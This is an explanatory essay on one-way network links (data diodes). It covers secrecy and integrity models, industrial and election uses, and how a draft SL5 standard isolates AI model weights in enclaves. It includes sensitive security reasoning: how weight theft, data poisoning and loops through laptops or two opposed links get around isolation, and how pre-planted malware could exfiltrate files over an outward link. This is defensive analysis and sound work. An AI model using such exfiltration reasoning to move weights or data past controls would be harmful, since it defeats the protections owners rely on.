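# Confidentiality and Integrity in One-Way Network Links: Which Direction a Model-Weight Enclave Needs

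## How a one-way network link works and what it can protect

A one-way network link, or data diode, is a network connection that can carry data in only one direction because its hardware has no physical means of carrying a signal the other way. The sending computer can pass files or measurements to the receiving computer, but nothing can come back. Armed forces and intelligence agencies install these links between networks with different levels of secrecy, and nuclear power stations install them between the systems that run the reactor and the office network.

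Power stations and intelligence agencies use the same device in opposite directions. A power station puts its control network on the sending side, so that measurements flow out to engineers and managers while no traffic flows in. This is an outward link, which carries data from the protected network to the outside. An intelligence agency puts its secret network on the receiving side, so that news, software and less secret files can come in while no secret goes out over the same fibre. This is an inward link. If the two swapped installations, the station would be open to commands from the office network, and the agency's link could only carry data out of its secret network.

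A secret archive and a power station differ in what they most need to prevent. Security engineers use the word confidentiality to mean that information does not reach anyone without permission to have it. This is nearly all that matters for a secret archive, where a file that names an informant must not reach the government he informs on. A power station has some secrets too, such as the guards' rota, but its temperature readings would be of little interest to a spy.

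Integrity means that only people with permission can change or control data and systems. At the power station, the worst case is an outsider changing the speed of a coolant pump. In the archive, a forger who secretly edits an old report to clear the wrong man violates integrity even though he steals nothing.

Availability means that data and systems work when authorized users need them. The station's operators need the shutdown command to work the first time. An archivist locked out of files by ransomware (malicious software that blocks access to data until the owner pays) has lost availability, even if no outsider reads the files.

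In *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten (2026) write that a system's integrity is safe from the outside if information cannot enter it, and its confidentiality is safe if information cannot leave. Both guarantees hold even if the receiving computer is compromised. An attacker who takes over the office machine that receives the station's readings still cannot send the reactor a command, and malware that enters the secret network through an inward link still cannot send files out. Neither direction gives a comparable guarantee of availability. An outward link keeps remote saboteurs away from the pumps, but it also prevents an engineer from restarting one from home.

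### A link from $70 of parts

Peter Story of Clark University and Gert-Jan den Besten of the Dutch Ministry of Defence built their link from off-the-shelf equipment, following instructions from the open-source project OSDD. It needs two media converters, which turn the electrical signal of a copper network cable into light and back again, and one fibre splitter, which divides the light from one fibre between two others.

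Ordinary fibre equipment uses two strands, one for each direction. Each converter therefore has a transmit port, with a light source behind it, and a receive port, with a light detector. Most of the work of making the link one-way consists of leaving a strand out:

1. Connect each computer by copper cable to its own converter. One computer is now the sender and the other the receiver.
2. Run a fibre from the sender's transmit port to the input of the splitter.
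3. Run one of the splitter's outputs to the receiver's receive port. The data travel along this path.
4. Run the splitter's other output back to the sender's own receive port.
5. Cover the receiver's transmit port with electrical tape.

The link does not work without the loop back to the sender. Before two Ethernet devices exchange data they go through autonegotiation, in which each signals what speeds it supports and waits for the same signal from the other. On a one-way link the receiver can never answer, so autonegotiation fails and no data move. The splitter solves this by feeding the sender's own light back into its receive port, which is enough for the procedure to finish. The tape covers the only light source at the receiving end, although no fibre runs from that port in any case.

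Story and den Besten paid about $70 for the parts on Amazon in the spring of 2025. Commercial one-way links can cost more than $100,000, though one source for that figure is a 2012 trade magazine article, and the highest prices may have changed since. The extra money buys proprietary software, features that vary by product, and sometimes a formal security evaluation. It is hard to say whether it also buys more reliable transfers, because vendors do not publish reliability figures. A 2024 industry survey found that fewer operators used data diodes than other security technologies, and suggested that the reason was their reputation for complexity and cost.

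In the laboratory set-up, the two test computers also shared an ordinary Ethernet cable, which the sender used to control the receiver during thousands of automated trials, and both were connected to the campus network. This is sensible for an experiment on transfer speed, but in a power station it would make the link useless because an attacker could go around it. A one-way link makes a network one-way only if there is no other path, such as a maintenance modem, a forgotten wireless card, or a second cable that somebody ran for convenience.

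### Firewalls, gateways and guards

Buyers easily confuse one-way links with several other devices placed between networks. The most common is the firewall, which passes or blocks traffic according to rules an administrator writes. A firewall rule that lets only inside computers open connections still allows two-way traffic, because data can pass in both directions once a connection is open. This is how a web browser receives the page it requests.

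Story and den Besten give a further reason, which holds even if a firewall's rules are perfect. An attacker who finds a flaw in the firewall's software can take it over and rewrite the rules. RAND (2024) put the number of critical software vulnerabilities reported over the previous decade at almost 30,000, excluding zero-days, which are flaws that attackers know about and vendors do not. Story and den Besten add that AI is now speeding up the discovery of zero-days. A hardware diode has no return strand of fibre, and a software flaw cannot add one. The "logical" data diodes that some vendors sell lack this protection because they use a very small operating system to enforce the direction. They run much less code than a firewall does, but the direction still depends on that code being right.

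A bare link is awkward to use because nearly all network software relies on replies. Two of the transfer programs that Story and den Besten tested sent nothing until somebody entered the receiving computer's hardware address by hand, because the usual way to find that address is to request it and wait for a reply. The receiving computer also cannot send an acknowledgement that data arrived, so the sender cannot detect lost packets. A unidirectional gateway solves these problems with software on each side of a one-way link, so that ordinary protocols appear to work across it.

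Story and den Besten give a small example. Sensors in a factory often publish their readings to a broker, a server that passes messages to subscribers. A short program on the sending side subscribes to all of the factory broker's messages and writes each one into the link. A second program on the receiving side reads the messages and publishes them to another broker on the business network. Office staff use that second broker and never connect to the factory's. Commercial gateways copy whole databases in much the same way.

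Gateway software can be large. Lidi, a transfer program from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, has 3,592 lines of its own code and depends on another 887,355 lines written by other people. A flaw in any of this code could give an attacker control of the computer running it, though the flaw would not change the direction of the link. On the receiving side of an inward link, that computer is part of the protected network.

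A guard inspects the data that cross between two networks and passes only what its rules allow. Designers began building guards in the late 1970s to let information out of classified systems safely. An early one sent outgoing email to a human reviewer, and a later mail guard automatically checked addresses, secrecy labels, attachment types and digital signatures. A guard can handle traffic in both directions and stop a particular message, whereas a one-way link passes any content, including a virus, that travels in the permitted direction. But a guard's protection depends on software, as a firewall's does. Designers try to keep the part that makes the decisions small enough for an outsider to check, and sometimes put it on a separate computer.

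### Model weights, SL5 and the weight enclave

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which encode what it can do. A leading model's weights take up several terabytes and are expensive to produce. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Training also takes data and know-how that money can't immediately buy.

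Copying the file takes none of this. According to RAND, a thief with a copy needs two more things to use the model. One is computing power to run it, which RAND estimated in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes). The other is the architecture, the layout of the network that the weights fit into. The architecture is a much smaller secret than the weights, many employees know it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the file. With both, the thief can run the model without the monitoring and restrictions that the developer applies to its customers. The developer still has its own copy, so it may not notice the theft, and it cannot get the stolen copy back. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. It cites press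 reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024.

RAND's study covered only theft, which is an attack on confidentiality, but noted that a model's integrity and availability matter as well. The later *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the American standards institute NIST, lists both model theft and data poisoning among the major threats to AI data centres. Data poisoning is an attack on integrity in which an attacker plants harmful material in the data a model learns from. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) names confidentiality, integrity and availability as the objectives, and applies them to research secrets and a model's inputs and outputs as well as its weights.

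The "SL5" in that title stands for Security Level 5, the highest level on a scale RAND developed. Each level describes a system that can withstand a stronger class of attacker, from amateurs at Level 1, through criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees at Level 3, to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at Level 5. Thiergart and colleagues write that a Level 5 operation might have the equivalent of a thousand people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The definition of Level 5 requires only a plausible claim that the system would thwart most such operations, and the experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about what that takes. Some thought the Level 3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder a Level 5 attacker.

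Nobody had reached SL5 when RAND wrote its report, and RAND judged the level impossible at the time without new development and probably help from national security agencies. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a short page from the group that drafted the standard, similarly says that current best practice at AI companies falls short. Network design is also only one part of the problem. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, extortion and armed break-in, and a one-way link cannot stop a bribed guard from carrying out a disk.

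The draft standard puts the weights behind two boundaries. The outer one surrounds what Thiergart and colleagues call the SL5 Network, where the company develops, trains and internally uses its most sensitive models. This network has no connection to any external network. It contains one or more weight enclaves, which are isolated parts of the network that hold only the systems with direct access to a protected model's weights. These systems train, run or adjust the model, or examine its internal workings. Each enclave occupies a single building or site, has no direct network connection to any other enclave, and runs only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed.

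An enclave still has to exchange data with the network around it. New code has to get in, as do questions for the model from researchers elsewhere in the company, and answers and experimental results have to get out. The draft requires a hardware limit on the speed of outgoing traffic, set so low that the weights would take impractically long to leave. This works only as long as the weights are far larger than anything the enclave legitimately needs to send.

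## The secrecy rule and the integrity rule behind the two directions

Story and den Besten derive the two guarantees of a one-way link from two sets of rules that researchers at the MITRE Corporation wrote for the US Air Force in the 1970s. The Air Force wanted a large shared computer on which people with different clearances could run programs at the same time, and a formal proof that it would keep their information apart. The MITRE reports cover programs and files inside one machine, but their rules also apply to networks because they govern only where information may move, and a one-way link controls that between the two networks it joins.

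### The secrecy rule: no read up, no write down

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) describes a computer as a collection of subjects and objects. Subjects are running programs, which act for the users who started them. Objects are what those programs use, such as files, data and other programs. Each subject and object has a classification, such as secret or top secret, and a set of need-to-know categories, which might be project numbers. A compromise happens when a program accesses information without the right clearance or a need to know it. Bell and LaPadula wanted a model that could rule this out with certainty, rather than only with some probability.

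A security level consists of a classification and a set of categories. One level is at least as high as another if its classification is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. Some pairs of levels therefore have no order. For example, a secret file about submarines and a secret file about satellites have the same classification, but neither file's level is above the other's, so someone cleared for only one project may not read about the other.

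The rule engineers call "no read up" lets a program read a file only if the file's level is no higher than the program's. People already treat paper documents this way, but on a computer the rule is not enough to keep files secret. Suppose an officer with a secret clearance uses a text editor that somebody has tampered with. The rule lets the editor open his secret files. If the editor then copies them into an unclassified file, an uncleared colleague can read the copy without breaking the rule.

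Bell (1974), in *Secure Computer Systems*, a later volume of the same series, argues for a further rule that closes this gap. A program that can read a high file while writing to a low one might copy information from the high file to the low one. The label on the low file would then be wrong, and the system would have lost control over who sees the information. So the system has to refuse that combination of accesses in advance. Bell calls this rule the *-property, and engineers usually call it "no write down".

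Bell's version gives each program a current level no higher than its user's clearance. The program may read files at or below that level and append to (add to without reading) files at or above it. It may open a file for both reading and writing only if the file is at exactly that level. This simplifies checking, since the system only has to compare each newly requested file with the program's current level, not with every file the program already has open.

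Appending to a higher file is the closest thing in the Bell–LaPadula model to an inward link. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) calls this "blind write-up" and lists it as one of two ways to move information from low to high without violating the model's rules. The other is letting a high program read a low file. An inward link performs the blind write-up in hardware. The low sender puts data into the high network and gets nothing back, not even an acknowledgement. If acknowledgements were returned, a program on the high side could vary their timing to signal secrets, creating a covert channel.

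### The integrity rule: no read down, no write up

The secrecy rule does not stop an uncleared program from corrupting a top secret file, because it allows the program to write to the file as long as the program cannot read it.

*Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (Biba, 1977) illustrates the problem with a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs use it, as do the military's logistics programs in a national emergency. Everyone should be able to read it and almost nobody should be able to change it, but no secrecy level achieves both. At the lowest level, everyone can read the routes, but only the programs with the least clearance can change them. At the highest level, hardly anyone can read them, and every program on the machine can write to them.

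Biba's solution is to give every subject and object a separate integrity level. A file's secrecy level depends on how much disclosing it could damage national security, and its integrity level depends on how much sabotaging it could. The route database would have a low secrecy level and a high integrity level. Biba thought a person's two levels would usually match, since someone the government trusts to keep a secret is unlikely to falsify it.

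Biba considered several ways of using these levels and recommended the one he called strict integrity. Under it, a program may write only to files at or below its own integrity level and read only files at or above that level. Engineers call these rules "no write up" and "no read down".

The ban on writing up stops direct sabotage, in which a low-integrity program overwrites an important file. The ban on reading down stops indirect sabotage. Reading a bad file does not itself change a good one, but a program may act on the bad data it reads, and a program that runs a bad subroutine does whatever the subroutine's author wanted. Biba compares direct sabotage to an assault with a knife and indirect sabotage to poison in somebody's food.

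He describes strict integrity as the "complement" or "dual" of the secrecy policy. The two match line by line, including a rule for when one program may invoke another, that is, send it a signal asking it to run:

| | Secrecy rule | Integrity rule |
|---|---|---|
| A program may read a file if | the file's secrecy level is the same or lower | the file's integrity level is the same or higher |
| A program may write to a file if | the file's secrecy level is the same or higher | the file's integrity level is the same or lower |
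| A program may invoke another if | the other's secrecy level is the same or higher | the other's integrity level is the same or lower |
| Information can move | only upwards or sideways | only downwards or sideways |

Biba proves the last line for integrity by following information along a chain of any length. One program reads file 1 and writes to file 2, another reads file 2 and writes to file 3, and so on. Write I for an integrity level. At each step the rules require

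I(file written) ≤ I(program) ≤ I(file read).

Each file in the chain therefore has an integrity level no higher than the one before it, so the last is no higher than the first. Low-integrity data cannot reach a high-integrity file, however many programs pass it along. The same proof works for secrecy with every inequality reversed. If S is a secrecy level, then S(file read) ≤ S(program) ≤ S(file written), so a secret can only end up in a file at least as secret as the one it started in. Both proofs hold even if the programs along the way are malicious.

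### What a link from A to B guarantees

Biba also applies his rule to sockets, through which a program exchanges data with outside devices. A program may send only through a socket whose integrity level is no higher than its own, and may receive only through one whose level is no lower. On a link from network A to network B, software on B receives what software on A sends, so the integrity rule permits the link only if A's integrity level is at least as high as B's. The secrecy rule works in reverse and permits the link only if B's secrecy level is at least as high as A's.

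The hardware removes any path from B to A over that link, regardless of the two networks' levels or contents, and this provides two guarantees.

A one-way link from A to B gives two guarantees. The first is that B cannot influence A, because anything that could do so, such as a command, a forged reading, an altered file, or a malformed reply that makes A's software fail, would have to travel from B to A. The second is that B's secrets cannot reach A, because they would have to travel in the same direction. As long as the hardware really is one-way, both guarantees hold even if attackers control every computer on both networks.

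The link guarantees nothing in the permitted direction. B receives whatever A sends, including any secrets that anyone or anything on A transmits. The data can also harm B, because they may be false or carry malware.

| | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Sending side (A) | Guaranteed: nothing on B can change or control A | Not guaranteed: A's secrets can go to B |
| Receiving side (B) | Not guaranteed: A can send B false data or malware | Guaranteed: B's secrets cannot go to A |

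The device is the same in every installation, so the right direction depends on which end holds the asset and what the asset's owner wants to prevent. The power station relies on the guarantee in the top-left cell of the table, and the intelligence agency relies on the one in the bottom-right cell.

Each link also provides a guarantee its owner has little use for. The power station's link stops the office's secrets from reaching the reactor's control network, and the agency's link stops its analysts from tampering with the public news feed they read.

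### An asset that is both secret and critical

Suppose a network holds something that nobody outside may read or alter, such as a weapon's launch codes and control software. The network has high secrecy and integrity levels. The network on the other side is the public internet, which is low on both.

An outward link from the weapon's network to the internet satisfies the integrity rule, because data go from high integrity to low, but breaks the secrecy rule, because they also go from high secrecy to low. An inward link satisfies the secrecy rule and breaks the integrity rule. Together, the two rules forbid links between these networks in either direction.

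Biba's report formalizes this by combining the secrecy level and the integrity level into a single access level. One access level is lower than or equal to another if its secrecy is no higher *and* its integrity is no lower, and information may move only upwards in this order. Biba combined the levels so that the Air Force could check both policies with the proof methods it already had for secrecy. Neither the weapon's network nor the internet is above the other in the combined order, so nothing may move between them, as with the submarine file and the satellite file.

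Assets that need only secrecy or only integrity are rarer than the usual examples suggest. An intelligence agency also needs its reports to be accurate, so an inward link from the internet, which can bring in forged documents and malware, breaks the strict integrity rule. A power station has some secrets, such as the guards' rota, though it can keep that rota off the network that feeds its outward link. An AI model's weights need both kinds of protection, since a spy would want to copy them and a saboteur might want to alter them. Owners of such assets have to either cut the connection altogether, which obeys both rules, or relax one of the rules.

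#### Relaxing the integrity rule

An owner who chooses an inward link keeps the secrecy rule but accepts data from a less trustworthy source. Biba describes three weaker policies that show what accepting such data can mean in practice.

Biba's ring policy keeps the ban on writing up but drops the ban on reading down. Outsiders still cannot overwrite anything important, but an important program may read what they have written and has to check it. For a link, this means leaving incoming files in a holding area until software inside the protected network fetches and inspects them. Biba treats this policy as a fallback where strict integrity is too cumbersome. Protection against malicious code then depends on programmers' habits or users' checks, and he did not think either could give real assurance.

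The low-water mark policy also lets a program read low-integrity data, but doing so lowers the program's integrity level to that of the data. The program can then no longer write to anything at a higher level. On an inward link, the receiving computer would count as no more trustworthy than the internet once it received its first file, and no important machine could rely on it. Biba found the policy awkward because a program could lock itself out of files it needed to change, and the only remedy was to restart it. For a receiving computer, the remedy would be to wipe it and reinstall its software.

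The third policy only marks each file with the least trustworthy source that could have influenced it. The marks would help an investigator work out how far a bad import might have spread, but they would not stop the import. Biba thought this policy suitable only for a mostly benign community.

#### Relaxing the secrecy rule

An outward link keeps outsiders from changing anything on a secret network but lets some information leave it. The secrecy model also provides for this. In the volume before Bell's 1974 report, the ban on writing down treated every program as if it might mix secret and public information. Bell's revision exempts trusted subjects, which may read high and write low at the same time, but only if someone demonstrates that the program will not leak in the way the ban is meant to prevent.

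A guard that releases files from a classified system is a trusted subject in this sense, and so is a program that encrypts secrets before sending them over a public network. Someone has to check each such program, and a one-way link doesn't make that check easier.

In Biba's view, removing the ban on reading down weakens integrity in the same way that removing the ban on writing down weakens secrecy. In both cases direct attacks remain impossible, but preventing indirect attacks, in which a malicious program works from a permitted position, is left to software that the designers have not proved correct.

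### Two links in opposite directions

A designer who needs traffic both ways might install two one-way links, one from A to B and another from B to A. A would then have neither the integrity protection of an outward link alone nor the secrecy protection of an inward link alone, because data could both enter and leave.

With both links in place, A gets neither protection. Both guarantees in the table depended on there being no path from B to A, and the new link creates one. The inward link protected A's secrets because there was no path from A to B, and the outward link creates that path. An attacker on B can send A a file containing malware, which takes over the receiving computer, works its way to the machine that feeds the outward link, and sends out secrets with a description of the network it has found. The attacker reads this and sends the next instructions, so the two links together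 allow ordinary two-way communication.

Biba's theorem about chains gives the same result in general form. A path from A to B requires that B's integrity be no higher than A's, and a path from B to A requires the reverse, so the rules allow both only if the two integrity levels are equal. The same argument applies to secrecy. The rules therefore permit an opposed pair of one-way links only between networks that are equally secret and equally trustworthy, where they would also permit an ordinary cable.

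An opposed pair of one-way links can still be useful, because the designer knows exactly where data enter and leave, and can put a different guard at each point or limit the speed of only one link. The limit on outgoing traffic in the draft SL5 standard is one such measure. But the protection then comes from the guards and speed limits, and the direction of the hardware adds little beyond keeping the two streams separate.

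A loop can also run through several networks. Suppose a factory's only network link is a one-way link out to its office. The office emails fault reports to the manufacturer of the factory's machines, and every few months a technician from the manufacturer brings a laptop and installs new software on the factory floor. Data can then travel from the factory to the office, on to the manufacturer, and back to the factory. The laptop is part of the path, just as a fibre would be, because the theorem applies to any object that one program writes and another reads.

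A designer can check for this by drawing an arrow for every way that data move between networks, including memory sticks and laptops. If the arrows lead from a network back to itself, all the networks on that loop have to be treated as one. The loop is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy network, and any secret on it can reach its most open one. Reaching the factory through the technician's laptop is slower and harder than reaching it through a cable, which may matter a great deal in practice, but the one-way link was supposed to make it impossible.

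### Tinfoil Chat and the clean start

So far, an outward link has protected integrity and an inward link has protected confidentiality. Tinfoil Chat, an open-source messaging system, uses one of each, both to keep messages secret from an attacker who can break into any computer on the internet.

Each user has three computers. The user types messages on a source computer, which encrypts them and sends them over a one-way link to a networked computer, an ordinary machine that passes them on over the internet. The networked computer sends messages from other people over another one-way link to a destination computer, which decrypts and displays them. The source computer has an outward link and the destination computer has an inward one. The designers assume that attackers can take over the networked computer, which never handles a readable message or a key that would decrypt one.

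In this design, the networked computer has low secrecy and low integrity. The destination computer has high secrecy because it holds decrypted messages, but the integrity rule gives it low integrity because it has to read data from the networked computer. With those levels, its inward link breaks neither rule. The source computer is high on both because it holds unencrypted messages and nothing from outside may tamper with it. Its outward link satisfies the integrity rule but breaks the ban on writing down, because it carries data from a high-secrecy computer to a low-secrecy one. The source computer therefore has to be a trusted subject in Bell's sense, on the grounds that everything it sends is encrypted.

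This justification holds only while the source computer runs the software its owner thinks it runs. The outward link helps because, once the machine is set up, no attacker can use the link to replace the encryption program or steal the keys by remote control. If the machine encrypted everything properly on the first day, no outsider on the network can make it stop doing so. The link therefore protects the secrecy of the messages by protecting the integrity of the computer.

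Secrecy over an outward link also requires the source computer to be free of malicious hardware and software when its owner puts it behind the link. If the owner installed a tampered copy of the program, or the computer came from the factory with malicious firmware, the malicious code could hide the keys inside messages that look normally encrypted. The link would deliver those messages to the networked computer, where the attacker could collect the keys without ever sending the source computer a command. The same requirement applies each time the owner installs an update from a memory stick.

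Biba's approach to integrity also assumes that somebody outside the system has already established that a program behaves properly. His rules only prevent its later corruption. He left the initial check to program verification, which his report doesn't cover. Similarly, a power station's outward link stops a saboteur from sending commands to the pump controller, but it can't stop the controller from failing on a certain date if it left the factory with instructions to do so.

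If the inward link is the destination computer's only connection, malware on that computer has no way to send the decrypted messages out, whether it was there from the start or came in with the first message. The computer does lose integrity, because the malware could delete messages or show the user ones that nobody sent.

A link's direction is therefore separate from its owner's objective. The direction determines which path is missing, and the objective is what the owner wants to protect. An inward link gives confidentiality whatever software runs behind it. An outward link gives integrity against the far side, and can also give confidentiality if the machine behind it starts clean and sends out only what it should.

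Tinfoil Chat also depends on keeping the source and destination computers separate. If one machine did both jobs, it would have one link in and one link out, and a malicious message could take it over and send out its keys. With separate machines, data move from the source computer to the networked one and on to the destination, and no wire leads back to the source. The hardware leaves open only one path back, through the user, who reads the destination computer's screen and types on the source computer's keyboard. Malware on the destination computer could display a message, apparently from a friend, asking the user to type a long string of characters into the source computer "to fix the encryption".

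## Industrial plants: links that only send out

Tinfoil Chat puts an outward-only link on its source computer to keep messages secret. Industrial plants use the same kind of link so that people outside can monitor the machines without being able to interfere with them.

### Why secrecy comes last in a plant

Operational technology means computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and signalling. In January 2026 the security agencies of seven countries, led by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, joint guidance on connecting these computers to other networks. The agencies point out that a break-in can injure people, pollute the environment or cut off an essential service.

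A false reading can make a controller close a valve that should stay open, and so can a correct reading that arrives too late. Stealing a temperature reading does not have this effect, and the reading is out of date within minutes. Plants therefore care about both integrity and availability. Many also run equipment too old to update, whose protocols don't let a controller check who sent a command. Anyone who can reach such a controller can probably operate it, so the plant depends heavily on its network boundary.

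The NCSC reports that industrial sites commonly put availability ahead of confidentiality and integrity, and warns them not to neglect the other two. It recommends encrypting traffic that crosses the plant's boundary, because an attacker who reads it may learn how to disrupt the equipment. Even readings with no other value to a spy could help an attacker plan sabotage.

### One reading on its way to the office

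Suppose a sensor on a coolant pipe measures 290°C and an engineer in the office wants to see the reading. A controller near the pipe reads the sensor. A database on the control network, called a historian, collects the value from the controller and stores it with the time.

Office staff want a copy of the historian, but database software normally sends copies only to a partner that replies. It opens a connection, waits for the other end to accept, sends the value and waits for confirmation. In a unidirectional gateway, software on a computer inside the control network supplies these replies by acting as the second database and confirming each value when it arrives. *One-way router*, a US patent (Brindle and Sellers, 2011), describes such a device. It generates the responses that standard network programs need, so the programs work unchanged, and data diodes separate its connections to the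 different networks.

The confirmation shows only that the gateway has the value. The sending software then takes the value out of the historian's protocol, adds a serial number and a checksum (a short number for detecting errors), and passes it to the one-way hardware. Software on the receiving side checks the message and writes the value into a replica of the historian.

The NCSC recommends putting this replica in a buffer network between the plant and the office, often called a demilitarized zone. Office programs log in to the replica through a web interface and never connect to the plant. When the engineer looks up the 290°C reading, her request goes only as far as the replica.

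An attacker who takes over an office computer and wants to slow the coolant pump can reach only the replica, which holds a record of the pump's speed but has no connection to the pump. He can change the record so that the office sees a false speed, but the pump will run as before. If he then takes over the receiving computer and orders it to transmit, the command stops at that computer's fibre converter. In the $70 link that Story and den Besten built, the converter's transmit port has no fibre in it and is covered with electrical tape.

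He could still try to act through a person. If the false figures look alarming enough, somebody in the office may phone the control room and ask for a change, so the operators should trust their own instruments over anything reported from the replica.

The gateway also protects the plant from failures in the office network. The NCSC asks plant owners to consider whether a failure in a business system could shut down a physical process. Here the historian gets its replies from inside the control network, so it keeps working even if the whole office network fails. But if the fibre breaks, the sending software goes on confirming values that never arrive, so someone on the receiving side has to watch for gaps.

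A plant under attack may also be able to keep the outward link running while it cuts its other connections. The NCSC suggests this for data whose loss would be dangerous or have national effects, such as the readings that a grid operator needs from a power station. It adds that staff may need extra checks that the values fall within the expected range. The link does not stop malware inside the plant from sending false readings.

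### What the rules ask for

The strictest rules on outward links apply to nuclear power. A 2009 regulation of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires every operator of a power reactor to have a cybersecurity plan. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) explains that the plan must protect the digital systems behind safety, security and emergency preparedness. The regulation covers attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and lets the operator choose the method of protection.

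Most operators base their plans on a published template. One such template, the NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71, describes a method that the agency's staff will accept. The NRC announced the current version, Revision 1, in February 2023 in *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023). The draft of that revision, released for public comment in February 2022, divides a plant's systems into five concentric levels. Level 4, the most protected, holds the systems whose compromise would harm safety or security. Data may flow only one way, from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2. The agency prefers that hardware enforce this, with the transmitter on the more secure side and the receiver on the less secure side.

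The same draft lets a computer at a lower level start a communication with a critical system above it if the operator fully justifies the exception and analyses the risk. Each exception restores some of the path that the one-way hardware removes, so the protection depends on how sparingly the operator grants them.

The NRC also states in the draft that a data diode alone does not meet the regulation. An attacker can get around it through the supply chain, removable media, a wireless connection or physical access to the equipment. The agency still counts a system behind a one-way device as indirectly connected to other systems. It expects the operator's staff to trace every cable from each critical device to its far end. Where they cannot follow a cable on foot, they may test it electronically instead.

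An industry template, NEI 08-09, has a similar design. According to *What Is NEI 08-09*, by the security company Tripwire, devices that limit data to one direction separate the levels with the greatest cybersecurity risk from the others.

These rules may change. In June 2026 the NRC published *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal to rewrite its security regulations for greater efficiency, and its *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) include a draft Revision 2 of Guide 5.71. NRC staff have also been studying, mainly for small and advanced reactors, whether "zero trust" designs, which check every request wherever it comes from, could replace or add to the present defensive architecture. Zero-trust checks run in software, so a plant that replaced its one-way hardware with them would lose the guarantee that comes from having no physical path back in.

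Most other industries have recommendations rather than legal requirements. The general reference in the United States is NIST's guideline, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023). The NCSC describes its principles as goals rather than minimum requirements. It advises plants to open all connections from the inside and, where possible, to let data flow only outwards. The simplest way to do this is with network rules and a protocol that does not wait for replies. For sites that face a high threat, the NCSC suggests considering hardware controls, including data diodes, because a configuration mistake cannot open a return path through a diode. It advises against opposed pairs of diodes in which software on the trusted side processes untrusted content and manages the two-way traffic.

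### Election results from a mint tin

Election offices face the same problem as plants. The computer that adds up the votes must publish its totals without letting anyone outside change the count. In *Secure Data Export and Auditing Using Data Diodes*, Jones and Bowersox (2006) note that many officials deny having any public network connection, but they question this when an office shows up-to-date results on a public server. Carrying the results out on a memory stick is no safer if the same stick is plugged back into the counting computer, because it can carry malware in.

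Their solution is an outward link so simple that an election observer with little knowledge of electronics can check it. They ruled out USB and Ethernet because both need low-level replies even to send data one way, and fibre optics because it is hard to tell which way the data go without taking the device apart. They chose the old RS-232 serial port, which can send without a reply. Two red LEDs flash the data and light-sensitive transistors pick it up. The circuit has fewer than 20 components and fits in a mint tin. Its two halves can stand on opposite sides of the window through which observers often watch the count.

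The patent they cite for an earlier data diode covered only transfers from an unsecured computer to a secured one, the reverse of what an election office needs. They also rejected the data pump, a related device that returns a very slow stream of acknowledgements to the sender, because even a single returning bit could carry the message "nobody is watching so it is safe to cheat now" to a rigged counting computer.

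The data are as simple as the hardware. Each line of plain text gives a precinct, a candidate and a number of votes, followed by a checksum. The checksum starts at c₀ = 0, and for each character with code mᵢ the computer works out

cᵢ = (5cᵢ₋₁ + mᵢ) mod 2¹⁶.

For each character, the checksum multiplies the running total by 5, adds the character's code, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 65,536. The receiver cannot request a damaged line again, so the computer sends the full results repeatedly. Jones and Bowersox leave the data unencrypted so that observers can attach their own receivers and read what leaves the counting room.

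### What the owner has to secure separately

Like Tinfoil Chat's source computer, a plant has to start clean, because an outward link does nothing about malicious code already inside. Jones and Bowersox suggest a partial defence for voting machines. Malicious code might work correctly during tests and start cheating on election day, but it would need the date. The machine needs a clock only to timestamp entries in its event log, so they place a diode inside the machine, between the part that collects votes and the part that keeps the log. Events can pass to the log, but the time can't pass back. The vote-collecting part also can't detect whether the log is working, so a light on the log unit shows whether the machine is ready for use. This defence would be harder to copy in a plant, where controllers run for months without a break and malicious code could count the seconds until a chosen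 date.

Updates also have to be clean. Voting machines need new ballot data before every election, and Jones and Bowersox's design does not cover the paths that carry it. Plants need new firmware, and the NRC wants operators to install it on systems behind a diode without circumventing the diode's protection. Maintenance laptops also bypass the link, and the NCSC gives the example of one infected laptop spreading malware through a production network.

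The owner must also be willing to let outsiders see whatever the link carries. A water company can probably accept this for its reservoir levels, but a chemical plant may not if its temperatures and timings reveal a secret recipe. The owner can choose which values the gateway copies, though this is a software setting on the sending side.

### What the link does to a data thief

A thief who breaks into an ordinary network usually works in steps. His program reports what it has found, he decides which computer to attack next, and he sends the program a stolen password or a new tool. An outward-only link lets the report out but stops him from sending anything back. The program has to come in some other way, perhaps on a laptop, with everything it will need to find the files and reach the sending computer. If it gets stuck, nobody outside can fix it, but it can still use the link to report where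 it got stuck, and the thief can prepare a better version for the next laptop.

Once the program controls the sending computer, it can send any file across the link, because the gateway software limited transmissions to readings but the hardware carries whatever that computer transmits. At one gigabit per second, 50 gigabytes of design drawings would cross in under seven minutes. The program gets no confirmation that the files arrived, so it might send everything several times, as the election computer does. The thief also needs to control a computer on the receiving side to collect the files, and the plant installed the link because it expected attackers there.

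The missing return path therefore hinders some thieves much more than others. A thief exploring an unfamiliar network loses most of his ability to adapt, but one who already knows which file he wants and where it is, or whose program can make good decisions by itself, loses much less.

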